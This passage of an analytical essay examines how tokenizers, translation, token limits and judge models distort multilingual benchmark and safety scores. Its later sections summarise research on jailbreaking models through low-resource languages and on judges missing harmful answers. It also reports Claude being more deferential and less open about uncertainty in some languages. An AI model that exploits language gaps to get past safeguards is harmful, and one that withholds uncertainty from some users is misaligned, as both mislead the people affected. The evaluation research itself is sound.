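Training on English questions cut in varied ways raised accuracy by about three points across the languages, however the test questions were cut. Ghosh and Jyothi call this an effective remedy for sensitivity to segmentation, but training on repeated questions with canonical segmentation produced most of the same improvement. Varying the cuts added 1.1 points when the test questions were cut randomly, and the relative drop in accuracy was unchanged. The model became better at the test without becoming noticeably less dependent on its usual tokens. Training on many segmentations from the beginning might work better than training on them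 briefly at the end.

### The nine languages left out

Ghosh and Jyothi excluded Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu from their main results. Qwen's tokenizer cuts text in these languages almost into single characters, which leaves few other ways to cut it. A typical FLORES sentence in Gujarati has about 13 valid segmentations with Qwen's tokenizer and around 10⁶⁰ with Gemma's. Many Armenian sentences have only one with Qwen's. Llama does not officially support these languages, so only Gemma, of the three models, could give a meaningful result.

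The exclusion keeps the comparison between models fair, but it removes the languages where the tokenizer is most likely to be a problem. Separate results for seven of them show what including them could have done. In Gujarati, Qwen's accuracy on the science questions falls only from 54.3% to 52.8% when the text is in single characters, while Gemma's falls from 60.8% to 50.3%. Read as a measure of robustness, this makes Qwen look much better, when its input has barely changed. (Few alternatives do not always mean a small loss. Random cuts still lowered Qwen's accuracy in Malayalam by 15%.)

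This fragmentation may already lower Qwen's ordinary Gujarati score. Cutting the input differently cannot show whether it does, because Qwen's vocabulary has few longer Gujarati tokens to use instead. Measuring the effect would require training a second Qwen on the same text with a tokenizer that has more of these longer tokens.

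## Claims that a model is equally capable in every language

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model to find out how much its tokenizer disadvantages Gujarati speakers. Their main evidence is usually the developer's own test scores, which some developers publish by language. Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, is calculated without byte or token counts, so it avoids the distortions that affect perplexity and bits per byte. Encoding can still affect accuracy, because some evaluators use surprisal to determine which answer a model chose, and most limit the number of tokens it can output.

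### What developers publish

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives the scores of four Claude models in 14 languages, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. The test is Global-MMLU, which extends the four-option questions of MMLU to 42 languages. Some of the results:

| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
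| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Anthropic claims "strong cross-lingual performance relative to English", which is a weaker claim than equal performance, and adds that performance varies by language. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* went further, claiming "consistent relative performance across both widely-spoken and lower-resource languages". In the table below that sentence, the older Haiku 4.5 scored 96.4% in Spanish and 52.7% in Yoruba. The current page omits the sentence, although its figures come much closer to supporting it.

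*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the South Korean company SK Telecom, measures consistency as the gap between the model's scores in its best and worst languages. On 400 questions in each of four languages, A.X K2 scored from 85.75% in Japanese to 89.75% in English, a gap of 4.00 points. Its predecessor's gap was 21.50 points, so the improvement is too large to be chance.

The technical report also says that A.X K2 approaches the most consistent competitors, GLM-5.1 (2.50 points) and Qwen3.5 (3.00). These differences amount to a handful of questions. If the four scores varied independently, a model that was equally good in all four languages would still show a range of about 3.3 points on average. The real figure is somewhat lower because all the languages share the same questions. The other two languages were Spanish and Chinese, so the test left out languages with little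 text online.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives less detail, reporting only one multilingual figure, an average of 92.6% on MMMLU, a professional translation of MMLU into 14 languages. A model that scored 94% in 13 of those languages and 74% in the other would have the same average. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* describes an open model with "multilingual support in over 140 languages", more than ten times as many as MMMLU covers.

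Some claims that sound like parity between languages compare a model with other models rather than with its own performance in English. OpenAI called GPT-5's language understanding "generally on par", but according to the trade magazine article *GPT-5* in MultiLingual, this meant on par with existing models. A chart in Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark* marks the best model in each language in green, so a model could be green in every language and still do much worse in Burmese than in German.

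### The argument from scores to capability

Suppose a model scores 90% in both English and Hindi. To conclude that it is equally capable in both, one has to assume that:

1. the questions are as hard in Hindi as in English;
2. the evaluator recognizes a correct answer equally well in both;
3. the model has as much room to work in Hindi;
4. the test is neither so easy nor so hard that a real difference disappears;
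5. the questions represent the other things people use the model for.

Extending the conclusion to "every language" also requires the tested languages to represent the untested ones.

### Questions after translation

Translation can make a question harder by garbling it, or easier by leaving a key term in English. *Apples to Apples* warns that machine translation without human checks adds errors to a test, and describes mathematics and reasoning as less sensitive to translation than other subjects.

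Translation errors are most likely to distort results in languages where machine translation is weakest. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) compares the languages that models are claimed to support with how the models behave on tasks in up to 203 languages. It uses a translation model, NLLB-200, to produce the prompts, so a model's failure in a small language may be due to a bad translation. MMMLU and the test used for A.X K2 avoid much of this problem by using human translators.

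Even a perfect translation keeps the original subject matter. MMLU includes questions on American law and history, so a high score in Yoruba does not show that a model knows any Nigerian law. Local benchmarks such as KMMLU for Korean and IndoMMLU for Indonesian test local knowledge, and *Apples to Apples* cites evidence that their results agree with people's preferences better than the results of translated tests do. But nobody has matched the local benchmarks for difficulty, so a model that scores 80% on both KMMLU and IndoMMLU may be much better in one language than in the other.

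The same problem affects two figures in the system card for Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2. Anthropic reports an average of 94.0% on Global-MMLU and 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. The MILU score is good evidence that the model knows a lot about India, but it isn't enough to tell whether the model knows as much about India as about America, because the questions differ. An average also doesn't show how well the model does in its weakest language.

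Grammar tests are harder still to compare, since each language has its own rules. MultiBLiMP tests whether a model prefers sentences in which the verb agrees with its subject, such as "the dogs bark" over "the dogs barks". It has 7 items for Gujarati and 4,615 for Old Russian. A model with 90% accuracy would get all seven Gujarati items right almost half the time. A perfect score is also compatible with a true accuracy of about 59%, where guessing would give 50%. For Old Russian, the margin of error at 90% accuracy is about one percentage point.

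More test items would not make the tasks equal. Chinese verbs don't change with their subjects, whereas Swahili has about ten noun classes to keep track of. Yang and colleagues do not say how to compare languages fairly when the rule differs in complexity.

### Choosing an answer by likelihood

Evaluators often have base models choose between given answers instead of writing their own. They compute the total surprisal of each option and treat the option with the lowest total as the model's choice. Using the total favours short options, so many evaluators divide it by the option's length, and the unit of length can change which option is chosen.

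Take the question of what ribosomes make, with the options *protein* (correct) and *DNA*. In Japanese, the options are タンパク質 and DNA. Suppose a model assigns the correct answer 12 bits and the wrong one 6 bits in both languages (the surprisals and token counts are invented):

| | English: protein | English: DNA | Japanese: タンパク質 | Japanese: DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal (bits) | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
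| Tokens | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Characters | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Bytes | 7 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Bits per token | 12 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Bits per character | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Bits per byte | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The lowest number in each language decides the answer:

| Rule | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | Wrong | Wrong |
| Per token | Wrong | Right |
| Per character | Right | Wrong |
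| Per byte | Right | Right |

The model's predictions are the same under both scoring rules, but one rule makes it look better in Japanese and the other makes it look better in English. Bits per byte selects both correct answers only by luck, because it favours any option in three-byte characters over one in Latin letters. It would also select タンパク質 when the correct answer was DNA.

Evaluators can avoid the effect of differing answer lengths by labelling the options A to D and comparing the surprisal of the letters. But this also tests the ability to answer by letter, which some models lack. Biderman and colleagues tested several models on English science questions in both formats. Mistral-7B's score rose from 50.1% with answer text to 72.4% with letters, while Falcon-7B's fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, roughly chance. If a model handles the letter format well in English but badly in Khmer, the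 gap between its scores will partly reflect the format.

Likelihood scoring is mainly a problem for research on open models. Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities it requires, as Biderman and colleagues note, so outside evaluators have to score the answers those models write. The scores for Claude and A.X K2 also come from models that reasoned before answering.

Written answers create a smaller problem, because a program has to find the answer in the text. If it searches for the word "Answer" followed by a Latin letter, it will miss a correct response that labels the options in Arabic script. An evaluator can catch this by reading a sample of the responses marked wrong in each language.

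### The same budget holds less text

Developers and evaluators also limit a model's output in tokens, and this limit shrinks with the token premium just as a context window does:

$$\text{equivalent English budget} = \frac{\text{token budget}}{\text{token premium}}$$

At a premium of 2.5, a budget of 8,000 tokens holds as much content as 3,200 tokens hold in English. With the premiums that Serval measured for Khmer, 8,000 tokens hold as much as about 2,500 English tokens with the GPT-5 family's tokenizer and only 560 with Mistral's.

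How much this matters depends on the language in which the model reasons. Suppose a problem takes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and 200 tokens of answer in English, and the same text takes 2.5 times as many tokens in the user's language. A model that does everything in the user's language needs 13,000 tokens, so a limit of 8,000 cuts it off before it answers. A model that reasons in English and translates only the answer needs 5,500, which is within the limit.

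*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that the models it studied reason in English whatever the language of the question. Reasoning in English protects their scores from most of the token premium. A user who asks the model to reason in Khmer to check its steps would lose that protection.

When a limit cuts off answers, the score depends on how the evaluator counts them. For example, a model might be able to answer 90% of Khmer questions correctly but have 10% of its responses cut off. Its accuracy is then about 81% if the evaluator counts the unfinished responses as wrong and 90% if the evaluator leaves them out. Anthropic leaves out unanswered questions and those that its safety classifiers blocked.

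At most 1.7% of the questions behind any score in Anthropic's table are missing for these reasons, so cut-off answers can't have hidden a large gap, but they could make a small one look smaller. Fable 5.2 scores 1.5% lower in Yoruba than in English. In the worst case, where 1.7% of the Yoruba questions and none of the English ones were left out, and the model would have got all the missing questions wrong, the true gap would be 3.2%.

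Anthropic's figures come from models run at their maximum effort setting, so the token limits were probably generous. A customer who chooses a lower setting to save money may see larger gaps between languages, and still pays more for the same content in any language with a high token premium.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test on which a model gets nearly everything right in English can make differences between languages look small. Suppose that the model correctly answers the easiest 90% of the questions in both English and Yoruba, and that it gets 80% of the rest right in English and 50% in Yoruba. Its overall scores are 98% in English and 95% in Yoruba. The gap is 30 points on the hard questions but only three points overall, and Anthropic's format would show the Yoruba score as 96.9% of the English score.

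Global-MMLU is close to this situation for the strongest models. Fable 5.1's average of 94.0% across 42 languages was only 0.4 points higher than the previous model's. Reporting results as percentages of the English score also makes the remaining differences look small. If Fable 5.2 got 95% right in English (an invented figure), a Yoruba score at 98.5% of that would be 93.6%. The error rate would rise from 5% to 6.4%, so Yoruba speakers would get almost 30% more wrong answers.

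At the other extreme, a model that can't do the task scores about the same in every language. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) tested models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on Global-MMLU, where guessing earns 25%. In one training setup, scores in eight languages, including German and Yoruba, ranged only from 23.7% to 27.5%. This 3.8-point range is narrower than A.X K2's, but it shows only that the models were guessing in every language. The study set the benchmark aside as too insensitive for models of this size.

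Guessing also inflates the result for a weak language when the developer reports it as a percentage of the English score. If the English score is 90%, a model that understood no Yoruba would still get about 28% by guessing, so Haiku 4.5's 52.7% reflects less understanding than it seems to.

The gaps can be much larger on harder tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps using software tools. On one group of tasks, the Chinese model Kimi 2.6 scored 51.7 in English, 37.1 in German, 36.9 in both Spanish and French, and 33.8 in Indonesian. The error ranges for English (47 to 56) and Spanish (33 to 41) don't overlap. On the other groups of tasks, the English score was 4 to 8 points higher than the Spanish score.

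Spanish, German and French have plenty of training text and modest token premiums with most tokenizers, so neither scarce training text nor high token premiums explain such a drop very well. The near-identical scores suggest that performance generally falls when a task isn't entirely in English, perhaps because the model has to mix languages. Claude's gap on such tasks may be smaller than Kimi's, but a score of 99.8% for Spanish on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence about performance on agent tasks.

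### Languages and abilities outside the test

Anthropic's table leaves out the languages with the most extreme token premiums, such as Khmer, Burmese, Shan and Amharic. Its results might not hold for them even if encoding had no effect, because they also tend to have little training text. Training text appears to matter more than encoding in the table, since Haiku 5.5 does worst in Yoruba and Swahili, which use Latin letters, and better in Hindi and Bengali, whose letters take three bytes each.

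*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that most languages are "largely absent from existing evaluations". It finds that evaluations of dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology and hacking are especially concentrated in English. In February 2026, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognized the need for evaluations in under-represented languages.

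*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a wider benchmark, covers 91 languages, so it can be used to check whether one overall ranking of models holds across them. When the questions are in the local language, Gemini 3.5 Flash has the best average, but a different model comes first in 36 of the languages. The order of the models below the top is fairly stable. When the questions are in English, GPT-5.5 has the best average, but a different model comes first in 63 of the 91 cases. Differences in language skill can't be the only cause, since the winner changes even more often when every question is in English. Regional subject matter could also contribute, as could chance when the leading models are close.

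Multiple-choice scores also show little about how well a model writes. A model can answer a question in Yoruba with just "A" or "B", so the test mostly checks whether it understands Yoruba and knows the subject. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* found that scores on the original INCLUDE correlated at 0.83 with scores on an English knowledge test, and concluded that INCLUDE mainly measures factual knowledge.

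The study proposes having a model translate English text into another language and back, then grading the result. The grades correlated at 0.94 with users' votes on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. The sample was probably tiny, because the p-value given for the first correlation, 0.029, is what six models would produce. Translating back into English can also hide poor writing in the other language if the model sticks closely to English wording.

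A model that is equally accurate in two languages can also behave differently in them. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) summarizes research that Anthropic published in July on the values Claude expresses in different languages. In English and Russian, Claude tends to challenge the user's assumptions. In Arabic it is more deferential, and in Indonesian it often carries out a request without mentioning its uncertainty. Someone using Claude in Indonesian could therefore get as many correct answers as an English speaker but less warning about the wrong ones.

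### What written answers and ample budgets can establish

The published scores are still informative. When a model writes its own answers and almost never reaches the token limit, the most direct effects of encoding are gone, so any remaining gap between languages needs another explanation.

Haiku 5.5's 13% deficit in Yoruba is a good example. Dividing by tokens or bytes can't have caused it, and the missing questions are too few. A bad translation is also unlikely to be the main cause, because Fable 5.2 answered questions from the same benchmark and lost only 1.5%. If the translators had made 10% of the questions unanswerable, Fable could hardly have done so well. (A stronger model may be better at working out what an awkward sentence means, so translation could still explain a little of Haiku's deficit.)

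Most of the deficit is therefore probably real, and Yoruba speakers can expect more wrong answers from Haiku. The tokenizer may still contribute, for example if Haiku has learned Yoruba's tokens badly. Fable's score shows at most that a stronger model can overcome that problem, which fits Lotz and colleagues' finding that the gaps between tokenizers were smaller in their larger models.

Fable's score in Yoruba was 98.5% of its English score on thousands of questions about law, medicine and physics. A model that read Yoruba poorly could not have done this, so the result rules out a large failure of comprehension on this kind of material. Users of earlier Claude models could not have assumed that those models were free of such a failure.

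Translated MMLU scores may overstate even comprehension, because MMLU has been public since 2020 and a model may have memorized many of the English questions and their answers. It would then need to understand the Yoruba version of a question only well enough to match it to the English original. Evaluators could test this by writing new questions after a model's training ends and having people translate them into each language.

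## What safety scores measure in different languages

Evaluators test a model's safety by sending it harmful requests and counting how often it helps. If the model misreads a request in Telugu, or writes instructions too garbled to follow, its safety score can improve, even though misunderstanding a question would lower its score on a knowledge test.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives an answer judged harmful. The refusal rate is the share of requests that it declines. These two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can also respond to a harmful request with something harmless or incomprehensible. Wrongful refusal, often called over-refusal, means declining a harmless request, and evaluators measure it on a separate set of harmless questions. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so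 the attack success rate means little without the rate of wrongful refusal.

### Compliance, competence and recognition

An answer counts as a successful attack only if the model complies, the answer is competent enough to do harm, and the judge recognizes the harm:

$$\text{attack success rate} = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{competent} \mid \text{complies}) \times P(\text{recognized} \mid \text{competent and complies})$$

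Here are invented figures for one model in two languages:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| The model complies | 10% | 25% |
| Its answer is competent | 95% | 50% |
| The judge recognizes the harm | 95% | 70% |
| Attack success rate | 9.0% | 8.8% |

The scores are almost equal, but the model complies 2.5 times as often in language B. It also gives more usable harmful answers there (12.5% against 9.5%), and only the judge's misses make B look slightly safer. Suppose the next version writes B as well as A and refuses exactly as often as before. Its attack success rate in B would rise to 16.6%, as if its safeguards had become much weaker. (The formula leaves out false alarms, in which the judge calls a harmless answer harmful. These raise the score.)

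Researchers also define a successful attack differently. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) counts harmful responses, while *Minionese* (2026) counts every response that a classifier does not label a refusal. If the classifier recognized every refusal, the second definition would give 10% and 25% in the example. This definition better measures the model's willingness to help, but it counts gibberish as a successful attack.

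The models' incompetence affected the safety scores in a joint exercise by government institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Both models are old because the exercise had already been presented in February 2025, in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). One French test told the model to avoid the subject of space travel, then asked it to decode a question about the first crewed moon landing. The model agreed, but decoded the text as a question about the largest country in the world, and this counted as acceptable. Many Telugu answers also counted as harmless because they had nothing to do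 with the request.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) makes the same objection to tests with open-ended answers, which often confuse safety with "basic grammatical failure".

### Translating the requests

Most multilingual tests use requests translated from English. The translations are finished before the tested model runs, so its tokenizer cannot affect them. Any distortion at this step comes from the translator or from a request that means something different in another culture.

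In the joint exercise, a request to "forge" handwriting was translated into Malay as a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to check 945 translations from MultiJail, a widely used set of 315 requests in ten languages. They found notable problems in 11%, and 4% were poor or unintelligible. One translation had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". If a model then explains how to warm up a car, the attack success rate counts that harmless answer the same way as a refusal.

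To find out how much such errors matter, Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model borrowed from educational testing:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The general safety of model $j$ is $\theta_j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ is its adjustment for language $L$. The difficulty of request $i$ is $\beta_i$, the overall difficulty of the language is $\gamma_L$, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of this request in this language. The factor $\alpha_i$ describes how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, although severe mistranslations were overrepresented among the most extreme values. Bad translations can therefore ruin individual requests without explaining most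 of the differences between languages. The fitted model cannot separate compliance, competence and recognition, because its data are the judge's verdicts, which combine all three.

Translation software can also refuse to translate a harmful request. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, warn that leaving out such failures without saying so would bias a test. In two of their datasets, 978 of 6,820 translations failed the first check, for reasons including refusals and missing messages. Repeated attempts reduced the failures to four.

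Another model, Gemma 3, also classified each request as harmful or benign. Of the requests it classified as harmful in English, it classified 6.7% as benign after translation. Much of this is probably classifier error, since even in English its labels differed from the original ones for 11.3% of requests.

### Answers under a length limit

The tokenizer can change a safety score when the model generates a response, because the same token limit allows less content in a language with a high token premium.

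*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages with a limit of 200 tokens. Two of the models, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, use the Llama 3 tokenizer, for which Serval measured a Hindi premium of 2.63. At that premium, 200 tokens of Hindi hold about as much as 76 tokens of English. Al Sahili and colleagues allowed 768 tokens for answers to safety prompts, which is equivalent to about 292 English tokens at the same premium.

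A cut-off can raise or lower a safety score, depending on which part of the answer it removes. In several languages of the joint exercise, models gave a warning and then harmful instructions. A cut-off could remove the instructions and leave the warning, making the model look safer. In Farsi, models often began refusals with an explanation and declined only later. If a cut-off removed the refusal, a judge could mistake the rest for compliance.

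*IndicSafe* has a separate label, "ambiguous", for answers that are vague, contradictory or incomplete. In one published example, the judge labeled a Kannada answer ambiguous because it began to address the question but was incomplete. Ambiguous answers make up 12.4% of all results, but in Odia they make up 53.8% for Qwen1.5 and 35.4% for Llama 3.3. Truncation or the models' poor Odia could explain part of this. But annotators found hedging or uncertain wording in 80% of the ambiguous cases, which a length limit would not cause.

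Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked for a tokenizer effect by running 5,000 requests through the IndicBERT and XLM-R tokenizers, and found no unknown tokens. This doesn't address the length limit, because a tokenizer can represent every character and still need many tokens, and because neither tokenizer belonged to a tested model.

Neither *IndicSafe* nor the joint exercise reports how many tokens the answers took in each language or what share reached the token limit. The joint exercise does not publish its limits, though its Cantonese annotator noticed that some answers stopped abruptly. Al Sahili and colleagues acknowledge that their limit cut off more answers outside English. Evaluators could easily record whether each answer ended on its own or reached the limit, and rerun the unfinished ones with a higher limit.

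The token premium matters less when a model answers in English. In the joint exercise, one model answered more than 75% of the Telugu requests in English, and one model answered half of the Cantonese requests in English. These scores measure how the model responds to Telugu or Cantonese requests, but much of the text the judge assesses is English. By contrast, both models in the tests by Al Sahili and colleagues answered at least 94.6% of the safety requests in the language of the request.

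### What the judge misses

Most large tests use a language model or a smaller classifier to judge the answers and have people check a sample. In the joint exercise, the judge model and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Farsi, 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean. They disagreed on 5% or less in each of the other four languages, including English. These percentages are not fully comparable because some languages had only part of the test. The Cantonese version left out the attempts to override a model's instructions, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages that included them.

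The Japanese team published enough detail to calculate what the judge missed. It compared the verdicts on 400 answers from each model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals according to the judge | 67 | 150 |

The annotators agreed whenever the judge labeled an answer unacceptable. But the judge identified only 51% of the unacceptable answers from Model 1 and 37% of those from Model 2. Its most common mistake overall was to accept a harmful answer because it contained a warning.

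Using the judge's labels instead of the annotators' can lower or raise the attack success rate, depending on how the rate is defined. If only harmful answers count as successes, Model 1's rate falls from 20% to 10%. If every response except a refusal counts, as in *Minionese*, the rate rises from 62% to 83%, because the judge misses more than half of the refusals. Some of the 400 requests were harmless, so these are not true attack success rates. The annotators could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

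These misses are easy to overlook in a summary. The judge and the annotators agreed about acceptability for 90% of Model 1's answers, which sounds good. Many papers instead give Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Most answers were acceptable, so two raters who assigned labels at random with these frequencies would still agree 74% of the time. That makes $\kappa = (0.90 - 0.74)/(1 - 0.74)$, or about 0.62. In *IndicSafe*, GPT-4o is the judge, and its agreement with human annotators ranges from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues report 0.80 to 0.83 across ten languages for GPT-5.2, although they relied on Google Translate for most of the languages. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models that also read images, reports 93.4% agreement between GPT-5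 and people across ten languages. None of these figures alone shows how many harmful answers each judge missed.

If people check a large enough sample in each language, evaluators can correct the score. Let $h$ be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags:

$$\text{true rate of harmful answers} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{h - f}$$

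For language B in the invented example, with no false alarms, this gives 8.75%/0.70, or 12.5%. The correction needs separate values of $h$ and $f$ for each language, and these values may also differ between models, as they did in Japanese.

Other evaluations translate the answers into English before judging them. *Minionese* does this because its classifier, WildGuard, is less reliable in other languages. Cohere's report on its own model, *Command A* (2025), translated answers from some languages and judged others in the original, depending on which worked better in a trial. Translation can reduce the judge's errors, but it may also turn garbled instructions into fluent ones or drop a dangerous detail. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) used two judge models instead of one in an exercise on AI agents.

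Safety scores depend on the judge's instructions as much as on its language skills. *IndicSafe* told GPT-4o to call an answer unsafe if it was harmful or factually incorrect. A quarter of the questions were harmless controls, such as one about the capital of Kerala, so a model could look more dangerous just by getting facts wrong. Qwen1.5 and a small Mistral model have the highest unsafe rates, 49.5% and 45.5%, but some of those answers may be wrong rather than harmful.

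### Classifiers as judges and as safeguards

Developers also use classifiers to block harmful requests or answers. Tests of these classifiers normally report recall, the share of harmful texts they catch, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts they wrongly flag. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful. *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares classifiers on seven multilingual test sets, highlights low false positive rates only for classifiers with a recall of at least 50%, because a classifier that flagged nothing would have a false positive rate of zero.

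*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier of this kind, warns that a classifier can have a strong F1 score in English and a much lower one in other languages. It therefore reports missed harm and wrongful blocking separately on PolyGuardPrompts, which has about 29,000 pairs of requests and answers in 17 languages. Both this test set and HaloGuard's own multilingual data were translated from English, so good results may not carry over to requests that native speakers write.

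Gemma 3's classification of the requests collected by Al Sahili and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the decline. It matched the original labels for 88.7% of requests in English, 88.4% in Spanish and 85.2% in Turkish, the lowest of the 12 languages. The drop is small, and mistranslated requests account for an unknown part of it.

A classifier that misses harm in Turkish lets more harmful answers through when used as a safeguard and counts fewer of them when used as a judge. If the same classifier did both jobs, the reported attack success rate could stay low because the judge would miss the same answers as the safeguard. The judge's own tokenizer could contribute to its errors, but these tests do not isolate that effect.

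### Averages over requests, runs and languages

Averaging adds no new tokenizer effect, but it can hide one from an earlier step. It can also hide opposite changes. Al Sahili and colleagues tested two small open models on the same translated items in 11 languages and in English. The largest drop in refusals was in Turkish:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, English | Llama-3.1-8B, Turkish | Qwen2.5-7B, English | Qwen2.5-7B, Turkish |
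|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses unsafe questions (XSTest) | 97.5% | 69.5% | 81.5% | 75.1% |
| Refuses harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 94.0% | 74.0% | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| Harmfulness of answers, out of 100 (StrongREJECT) | 1.5 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 |

Llama refuses far fewer unsafe requests in Turkish than in English, and its answers are more harmful. Qwen also refuses fewer, but its harmfulness score is slightly lower than in English. That difference could be chance, and the two scores come from different requests. Weaker Turkish, truncated answers or a judge that misses more harm in Turkish could also keep the score low. Qwen also wrongly refuses more safe questions, rising from 6.4% in English to 20.6% in Turkish and 23.7% in Bengali. So it is worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones outside English, and a single combined safety score could easily miss this.

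Zhang and colleagues also found differences between developers. They tested 61 configurations of 16 commercial models on MultiJail, running each request ten times. OpenAI's models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 configurations failed more often in English than in any other language, including all 16 from xAI's Grok family, whose attack success rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the 22 configurations differ only in their sampling settings, so they represent far fewer separate models. Misunderstanding does not explain Grok's lower rates outside English, since only 2.2% of its checked answers showed that the model had not understood, and correcting for this changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

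Repeating each request matters because models were less consistent in languages with little training text. Suppose a model always complies with the same 10% of requests in English, while in Swahili it has a 10% chance of complying each time it receives any request. In a single run, the attack success rate is 10% in both languages. After ten attempts at each request, the model would have complied at least once with 10% of the English requests and, if the attempts are independent, 65% of the Swahili ones.

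A strict measure of consistency can exaggerate differences between languages. In *IndicSafe*, all 12 translations of a request received the same label in only 12.8% of cases. If each language independently had an 84% chance of receiving the request's usual label, all 12 would receive it only 12% of the time. Some of the disagreement must also come from the judge, whose labels often differed from human labels.

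### Which languages the tests leave out

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that researchers had studied English about ten times as often as Chinese. They also show that an average safety score can hide a low score in one language. Vicuna, an older open model, averaged 69.32 but scored only 18.4 in Bengali.

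Even when a dataset lists a language, it may contain little data in it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examines 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French and concludes that claims of coverage "routinely dissolve on inspection" of a single language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticizes earlier reviews for grouping African languages under a generic "low-resource" label, which makes it hard to tell which ones anyone has tested.

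The joint exercise, *IndicSafe*, MultiJail and the collection by Al Sahili and colleagues each cover 10 to 12 languages. None includes the languages with the highest token premiums, such as Khmer and Shan, where a fixed length limit would distort scores the most.

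## Whether tokenizers explain why safeguards fail more often in some languages

Two studies from October 2023 found that safeguards failed much more often in languages with little text online. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, the average rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from about 11% to 55% as the amount of available text fell. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* reported that attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time in English and nearly half the time in languages such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. Hmong and Guarani had lower rates because more of GPT-4's answers were unclear. All four languages use Latin letters, so three-byte characters can't explain those failures, although the tokenizer may still have split the words into many small pieces.

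The gap has narrowed in commercial models. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) compared English with four low-resource languages. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of direct requests in any of them, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English. But Zhang and colleagues, whose models include some from late 2025, found that DeepSeek failed most often in English in all four configurations, though its overall rate in that study was only about 3%. Different model versions or judges could explain the disagreement.

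Small open models still refuse harmful requests much less often in languages with little web text. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, all released in 2024, in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a share above 1%, 78.9% in those between 0.1% and 1%, and 43.9% in those below 0.1%. These studies all appeared by June 2026, so they don't cover the flagship models released since.

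### Three explanations for one correlation

There are three main candidates for the cause:

1. **Training coverage:** safety training included few examples in the language, so the model did not learn to refuse there.
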